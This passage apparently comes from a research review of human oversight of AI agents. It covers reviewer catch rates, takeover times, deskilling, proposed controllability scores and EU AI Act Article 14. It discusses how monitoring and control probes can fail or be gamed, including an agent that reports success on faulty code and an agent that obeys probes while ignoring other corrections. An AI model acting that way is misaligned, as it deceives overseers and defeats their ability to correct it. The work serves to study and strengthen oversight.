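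The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned people about busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Some became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately. A tool that sorts agents' requests could distract a developer in the same way.

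The corrected formula counts waiting as time the operator spends. In the example, each robot needs three minutes of attention in an 18-minute cycle, so one person could in principle serve six robots if the waits were acceptable. The formula's lower figure makes sense for a drone flying into danger. It is too pessimistic for a coding agent that stops safely until someone approves its next command, because the wait only delays the work. If the agent keeps working, however, it can do damage during the wait.

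Neglect time is also harder to measure for AI agents than for simple robots. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that stops when it meets a tree, which anyone watching can see. An agent that has written faulty code may keep working and report success. Its neglect time then appears long because nobody has noticed the failure.

Trust matters too, since a person who distrusts a robot will step in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two common formulas overestimated fan-out, and its new model implies that this error grows as the person's estimate moves further from the robot's real ability. Fan-out is also easy to manipulate, since slowing a robot down can increase it by delaying the point where the robot needs help.

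Fan-out can therefore help a company estimate how many agents a developer can keep working, but it doesn't show whether the developer would catch a harmful action. For it to show that, neglect time would have to end when the agent is about to do something a competent reviewer would want to see, even if the agent hasn't asked for help.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This threshold may carry over to AI review better than the other numbers from this research because it describes people more than machines. It is also close to the 80% used for alarms. If reviewers were busy 70% of the time, the company whose agents propose 1,000 actions an hour would need about 15 of them to read every full log, instead of 10.7.

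### Taking over from an automated car

Some automated cars let the driver do something else but ask them to take over when the system reaches its limits. Takeover time is the time from this request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first intervention, such as steering or braking. In that time the driver must notice, understand and start to act, as a supervisor must to stop an AI agent during a run.

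Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this range probably reflects how urgently people had to act. In one experiment, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, participants given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. The second group had little reason to hurry, so its result doesn't show how fast they could have acted. For the same reason, the 16.3 seconds people spent on a plain approval prompt is the time they chose to take, which may be more or less than a good decision requires.

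Drivers also took over sooner if they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, if the request used sound or vibration, and if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. The benefit of earlier experience suggests that tests of people who supervise agents should measure responses to the first emergency separately, since later responses may be faster.

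A system that gives drivers only the mean takeover time would leave many of them too little time. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that collisions are outliers of this kind. They also note that the combined studies measured how soon drivers acted, not how well. Liang and colleagues found that extra time helps up to a point, after which results get worse, perhaps because drivers treat a very early request as a false alarm.

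These response times don't apply directly to supervising AI agents. A driver can often see at a glance that the road is blocked, but an average adult can read only about 11 words in 2.72 seconds. A company could instead measure the time from a planted harmful action to the moment the supervisor stops the agent. It should compare the slowest responses, not the average, with the time the harm would take. It should also count the supervisors who never respond, because an average response time leaves them out.

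In a test-track study with Volvo, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it and the experimenters had told them about the system's limits. The researchers concluded that drivers must understand that they need to act, not just keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

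This finding probably applies to agents better than any takeover time does. A developer who expects the agent to be right can read a dangerous command and still approve it, and eye tracking would not reveal the problem. The exact share of failures is less informative, because a car in the road is much easier to recognise as a danger than most commands.

### Ironies of automation and the loss of skill

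People who take over from a machine also need to know how to do its job. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation undermines this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer control the process every day lose their manual skill and their feel for how the process behaves. But failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the job is harder than normal. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

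Bainbridge also pointed out that if designers give a decision to a computer because it decides better than people, the person who monitors it is poorly placed to tell whether a particular decision is right. More practice may not solve this problem, which also applies to a developer who reviews code that they could not have written.

Later evidence suggests that some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of other work, reviewers of AI agents are at particular risk of losing their skills, since their work is almost entirely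 mental.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period was only a few months.

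This kind of measurement also suits the review of AI systems. Every few months, a company could have its reviewers judge a similar set of actions without AI help and see whether they catch fewer of the harmful ones. Reviewers who read an agent's code may keep some of their skill because they still practise part of the job. Those who mostly approve summaries get less practice, so the company should test the two groups separately.

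### Patent examiners with less time

Examining patents is more like reviewing an agent's output than driving or answering alarms is. Each application describes a different invention, the applicant wants it accepted, and its faults may be hard to find. The examiner has to search earlier patents and publications for evidence that the invention isn't new.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used a US patent office rule as a natural experiment in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). The office expects examiners in higher grades to work faster, so a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After being promoted, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average,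 as Naito recounts.

The patent-office comparison is better evidence of the effect of time than records of how long individual reviewers chose to spend. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers who fixed silent faults took longer than those who missed them, but they may have been more careful people. The patent office changed the time allowance itself, and the comparison was between the same examiners before and after the change.

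Promotion changes more than the time examiners have for each decision. They also gain experience, but this should improve their decisions, so it can't easily explain weaker patents. Supervision is a more plausible alternative explanation, because senior examiners work more independently and this could make them more lenient. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of time as cleanly as a randomised experiment would, but it is still the strongest evidence here that less time per decision causes worse decisions.

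The examiners' errors could have two sources. An examiner who became more lenient would accept more doubtful applications, which would lower the average quality of granted patents. In signal detection terms, this is a change in the threshold for refusing. But the examiners also searched less, so they had less evidence to tell good applications from bad ones, which would reduce their sensitivity. Asking hurried examiners to be stricter would address only the leniency.

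Lack of time may push examiners towards approval because the law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the office can show a reason to refuse it. An examiner who hasn't found such a reason by the deadline has little choice but to grant the patent. People who review AI agents' commands often face a similar imbalance. Approving a command takes one click and lets the work continue, while refusing it may require the reviewer to explain what the agent should do instead.

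Cutting review time probably harms the review of AI agents' actions as it does patent examination, but not to the same degree. Examiners have hours for each application, while agents' reviewers often have seconds, and nobody has shown that losing a tenth of the time does equal damage in both cases. The damage could be worse when reviewers have only seconds, because they may not even finish reading. It could also be smaller for simple commands that an expert recognises immediately.

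A company could measure how review time affects accuracy by randomly giving reviewers 15, 30 or 60 seconds for each of a set of agent actions, including planted harmful ones, and comparing the catch and false-alarm rates. This would improve on the patent office study because only the time would vary, whereas promotions there changed other things too.

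## Proposed measures of controllability and legal tests of oversight

Alarm limits, fan-out and takeover times each describe one part of a supervisor's job. Several authors have tried to describe people's overall ability to notice, stop and correct what an AI system does. In debates about autonomous weapons, this is called "meaningful human control", but the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, according to *Human-controllable AI*.

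### A running score for military agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents, such as a group of surveillance drones. The aim is to stop asking whether a person controls a system, yes or no, and to track a number that rises and falls during a mission. The score uses six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Calculation | Alert below |
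|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant by their instructions and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | How much a correction changed the agent's behaviour, as a share of the intended change, relative to a target | 0.6 |
| Shared beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, relative to a maximum | 0.6 |
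| Irreversibility | Share of the agent's budget for irreversible actions that remains | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, relative to a maximum | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | Share of agents that answer a test command correctly and follow their last orders | 0.7 |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 they need explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2, they switch to a safe behaviour, such as returning to base.

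Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an adversary feeds them false sensor data. Three drones identify a valuable target with high confidence, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target, but one drone redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's belief state, and the score rises to 0.86 by minute 45.

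This is a worked example, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration and that the scheme might overload operators. The thresholds also conflict. Once an agent has spent just over 40% of its budget for irreversible actions, the fourth measure falls below 0.6, and the rules freeze the rest of the budget. The agent could never spend the other 60% unless the commander enlarged the budget, and the alert at 0.3 would come long after the freeze. Taking the lowest measure makes sense only if 0.6 is equally worrying on all six measures.

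The Control Quality Score can also be high when the operator isn't paying attention, so automation bias could raise it. Suppose an operator adopts every assessment the agent makes and confirms each status summary without reading it. The gap between their beliefs is then zero and the last confirmation is always recent, so two of the six measures are close to perfect. The other four mostly depend on how the agent behaves.

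Sahoo includes tests during the mission, called control probes. These are small, harmless commands, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, that show whether the agent still obeys. Testing whether the operator would notice a bad decision would require deliberately inserting one.

### Time, attention and the means to intervene

An older approach asks whether people would have the opportunity to step in. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide from before today's agents, rate this opportunity on four indicators:

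- Time delay is the rough time between an AI system's output and its effect, such as seconds, minutes or hours.
- Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day that an operator monitors the system when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks if nobody monitors it regularly.
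- Correctability runs from 0 if an operator can't correct a failure to 5 if doing so is trivial.

The indicators are based on accident theory, not on measurements of how often operators prevented harm. They are mainly useful for ruling out oversight arrangements. For example, if an agent can do damage within minutes and a person checks it only once a week, the oversight is inadequate even if it scores highly on observability and correctability.

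They are less informative about approval prompts. The agent waits for an answer, so the reviewer can take as long as necessary, and protection depends on how carefully the reviewer pays attention. Hours of monitoring are a poor measure of this, because a developer who clicks through prompts all day would get a high rating.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, looks at what people can do once they decide to intervene, and ranks the options by mental effort:

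| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision for now | Stops automatic parking while children pass |
| 2 | Takes over or changes one decision | Drives past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current case | Lowers a car's speed on a scenic road |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed |
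| 5 | Changes how the system handles some future cases | Delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes and allows for side effects | Postpones several household appliances until the sun is out |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not measure anyone's effort. The scale also starts after the person has decided to intervene, so refusing an agent's command would be level 1, the easiest, even though recognising that the command is dangerous may be the hardest part of the job.

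Herrmann also suggests, more practically, that interventions should expire. Some truck drivers switch off an automatic braking system near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that paused the system for a set time would prevent this. Permissions for coding agents could also expire, so that a developer who lets an agent run any Python program for one task doesn't leave that permission in place for months.

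Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that having the means to intervene is still not enough for control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal requires a repeating loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It also requires what the cybernetics researcher Ashby called "requisite variety", meaning enough different responses for the situations that arise. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat takes one reading a year.

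A reviewer who can only approve or refuse may have too few options. If an agent asks to delete a folder in which half the files are still needed, approving loses those files and refusing leaves the work undone. The reviewer needs a third, such as editing the command.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they refused only 13.6%. An inspector could see from the interface that refusal was possible, but would have to watch people use it to learn how often they refuse. The framework helps to locate a failure in the loop, but it has no scale for how much control somebody has.

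### Rating an organisation's supervision

Manheim and Homewood offer a maturity model, a scale for how systematically an organisation supervises its AI. They adapted it from one part of a Microsoft model for responsible AI:

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts controls without defining the risks or publishing how the controls work |
| 2 | Publicises its measures, but they miss key risks |
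| 3 | Publishes a correct account of risks and supervision methods, but doesn't monitor every important risk |
| 4 | Matches supervision to risks and documents this, but only in some phases of development or without continuous monitoring |
| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, documents this before even internal use, and watches for new ones |

An auditor could apply much of this scale by reading documents, which makes it practical, but a company might describe its approval prompts thoroughly and still have reviewers who miss most harmful actions. Manheim and Homewood have not tested whether organisations at higher levels prevent more harm.

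They also provide a form for describing each method of supervision, including the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail. A company could use the form to state that its approval prompts are adequate only while the coverage ratio stays above one and reviewers catch at least 80% of planted faults. An auditor could then check that claim against results.

### What the proposals leave out about reviewers

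Each of the five human limits corresponds to something that an organisation could observe. Experiments and usage records already contain examples of all five, but the proposals largely ignore them:

| Human limit | Observable quantity | Example | Do the proposals measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | Time per decision | Median of 16.3 seconds for a plain prompt and 38.6 for a full log | No. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate only the time before harm |
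| Proactivity | Unprompted interventions | Experienced Claude Code users interrupt about 9% of turns | Partly. Williams and Yampolskiy record hours of monitoring, and Herrmann classifies interventions without counting them |
| Expertise | Gap in catch rate between experts and novices | Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners 17% | No |
| Attention to detail | Catch rate for subtle faults | 1 of 12 programmers fixed a wrong comparison sign | Partly. The detection rate in Manheim and Homewood's formula would cover it if testers planted subtle faults |
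| Reliability | Decline over a session | Refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5% | No |

Filling the gaps would take care, because several of these quantities can look good even when oversight is poor. A reviewer who never catches a fault shows no decline over a session, and there is no gap between experts and novices if both groups catch only 10% of faults. A low number of interventions may mean that the agent works well, and Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a sign that somebody should permanently reconfigure the system. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate alongside the gap and the decline, and to know how many interventions were necessary.

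### Averages, products and minimums

A single score can hide a failure if it combines its parts badly. Suppose a person sees every decision, for a coverage score of 1.0, but catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, for a detection score of 0.136. The average is 0.57, which looks tolerable. The product is 0.136, which is the share of dangerous decisions the person stops if every refusal works. The average is misleading because a person must both see a dangerous action and recognise it to stop it, so good coverage can't compensate for poor detection.

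Sahoo's rule of taking the lowest part's score would also give 0.136 here, but it gives too high a score when several parts are mediocre. If coverage, detection and remediation are each 0.7, the lowest score and the average are both 0.7, but the product is 0.34, so about two-thirds of the harm would get through.

Multiplying success rates suits steps that must all succeed. If a person and a classifier can each stop an action independently, the chance that both miss it is the product of their miss rates. Neither calculation accounts for false alarms, and neither works for ratings such as 4 out of 5 for correctability, since a 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a 2.

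### The person, the interface or the whole arrangement

A catch rate depends on the interface and the items being judged as well as on the reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people caught 45% of unsafe actions with a plain prompt and 76% with the ledger, which stated each action's consequence. A company that scored only its reviewers might retrain them when the problem was the prompt.

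The combined result of human and automated oversight matters most to anyone the agent could harm, but it can hide how little the human contributes. In Anthropic's study, the classifier alone blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised this to 89.6%. A company with these results could truthfully report that its "human-supervised" system stopped nearly 90% of dangerous commands, even though the classifier blocked almost all of them without human help.

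An organisation that claims a person is in control should therefore report the catch rate with and without that person's decisions. The comparison would also show whether the person makes the results worse, for instance by overruling a classifier that is right.

### When reviewers know about the score

People change their behaviour when a score affects them. If an employer rewards only the catch rate, reviewers can improve it by refusing more actions, including harmless ones. If the employer sets a minimum time per decision, reviewers can leave the prompt open while they do something else. Planted tests are harder to game, but only if they look like ordinary work. Sahoo requires control probes to be indistinguishable from routine commands, because an agent could otherwise obey the probes and ignore other corrections. Reviewers who recognised planted faults could similarly review only the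 tests carefully.

Managers have an incentive to inflate the score too. A company that picks its own planted faults can raise its catch rate by picking obvious ones, so someone who doesn't benefit from a high score should pick the faults.

Knowing about the tests could also make reviewers more careful, since any action they review might be a test. That improvement would be real while the tests continued, but a company that tested its reviewers for one month a year might overestimate how well they worked in the other eleven. Neither Anthropic's study nor Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment can show how large this effect is, because neither compared people who expected a test with people who didn't.

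An automatic score gives attackers another target. Sahoo warns that an enemy could feed drones false data to lower their Control Quality Score and force them into a restricted mode. The proposed defences include randomly varying the thresholds and keeping them secret, although secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the thresholds were sensible.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). According to the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output,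 and to stop the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Most of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do rather than their actual performance, which a catch rate measures. A reviewer with a working stop button and good training might seem to satisfy the list without ever stopping a harmful decision. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, but the article doesn't define it in numbers.

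The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations that use high-risk systems must still ensure that the overseers are competent.

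According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Writing software is not a listed use in itself, so Article 14 probably won't cover the approval prompts of most coding agents.

Some systems in the listed fields may also avoid the Act's requirements. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act is not retroactive. A company that puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027 might never have to comply unless it significantly changes the system. Systems for public authorities would have to comply from the end of 2030.

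### The one number in the article

Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a match from a biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* notes that this is the only place where the Act specifies how many people must take part, and that a second person who only countersigns is not enough. The rule has exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

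The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when the two people's mistakes are independent. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. If the second person copied the first, the figure would stay at 20%. It would probably fall between the two if both people examined the same blurred photograph.

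Requiring a set number of reviewers therefore does not guarantee a good catch rate. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous actions would together catch about 25%.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may review. Technical standards or official guidelines could still set such numbers. The Commission said it proposed delaying the high-risk rules so that these standards and guidelines would be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Manheim and Homewood had already criticised the Act for assuming, without giving evidence, that oversight works and for leaving standards bodies to define it. The alarm limits in process plants show that a standard can set a numerical limit on an operator's workload.

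### Should the law require planted tests?

The case for requiring planted tests is that override buttons, ordinary logs and reviewers' own confidence are poor evidence that oversight is effective.

The tests need not take much of the reviewers' time. Planting one test item for every 100 ordinary ones adds about 1% to their workload. After 10,000 ordinary decisions, the organisation would have 100 test results, enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about ten percentage points. A small employer with 500 decisions a year would get only five results a year, so it would have to pool them with those of other users of the same system.

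The practical objections are stronger in some fields than others. In hiring, competent reviewers may disagree about whether the AI was right to reject a candidate, so the tests could cover only clear errors, such as a misread qualification. The organisation must also make sure that a missed test harms nobody. It could use invented applicants, or automatically cancel the planted decision before it takes effect. Cancelling is easy when a rejection letter has not yet been sent, but harder when the system acts at once.

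Planted tests also cover only the harms that testers think of, and they may make harm seem more common than it is. A legal pass mark would strengthen the incentive to plant easy faults. Employers might use the results to punish reviewers for failures caused by a bad interface or an impossible workload.

These objections weigh more heavily against a pass mark than against a duty to test. A law could require organisations to let an outside body choose the planted faults, and to report the catch rate with the false-alarm rate and the workload. The outside body could give the same items to unhurried experts. If the experts caught 90% and the working reviewers 40%, the organisation would have to explain the gap. If both caught 40%, the items may be too hard for people to judge with the evidence available. Without that comparison, an 80% pass mark might be trivial for one set of faults and unattainable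 for another.
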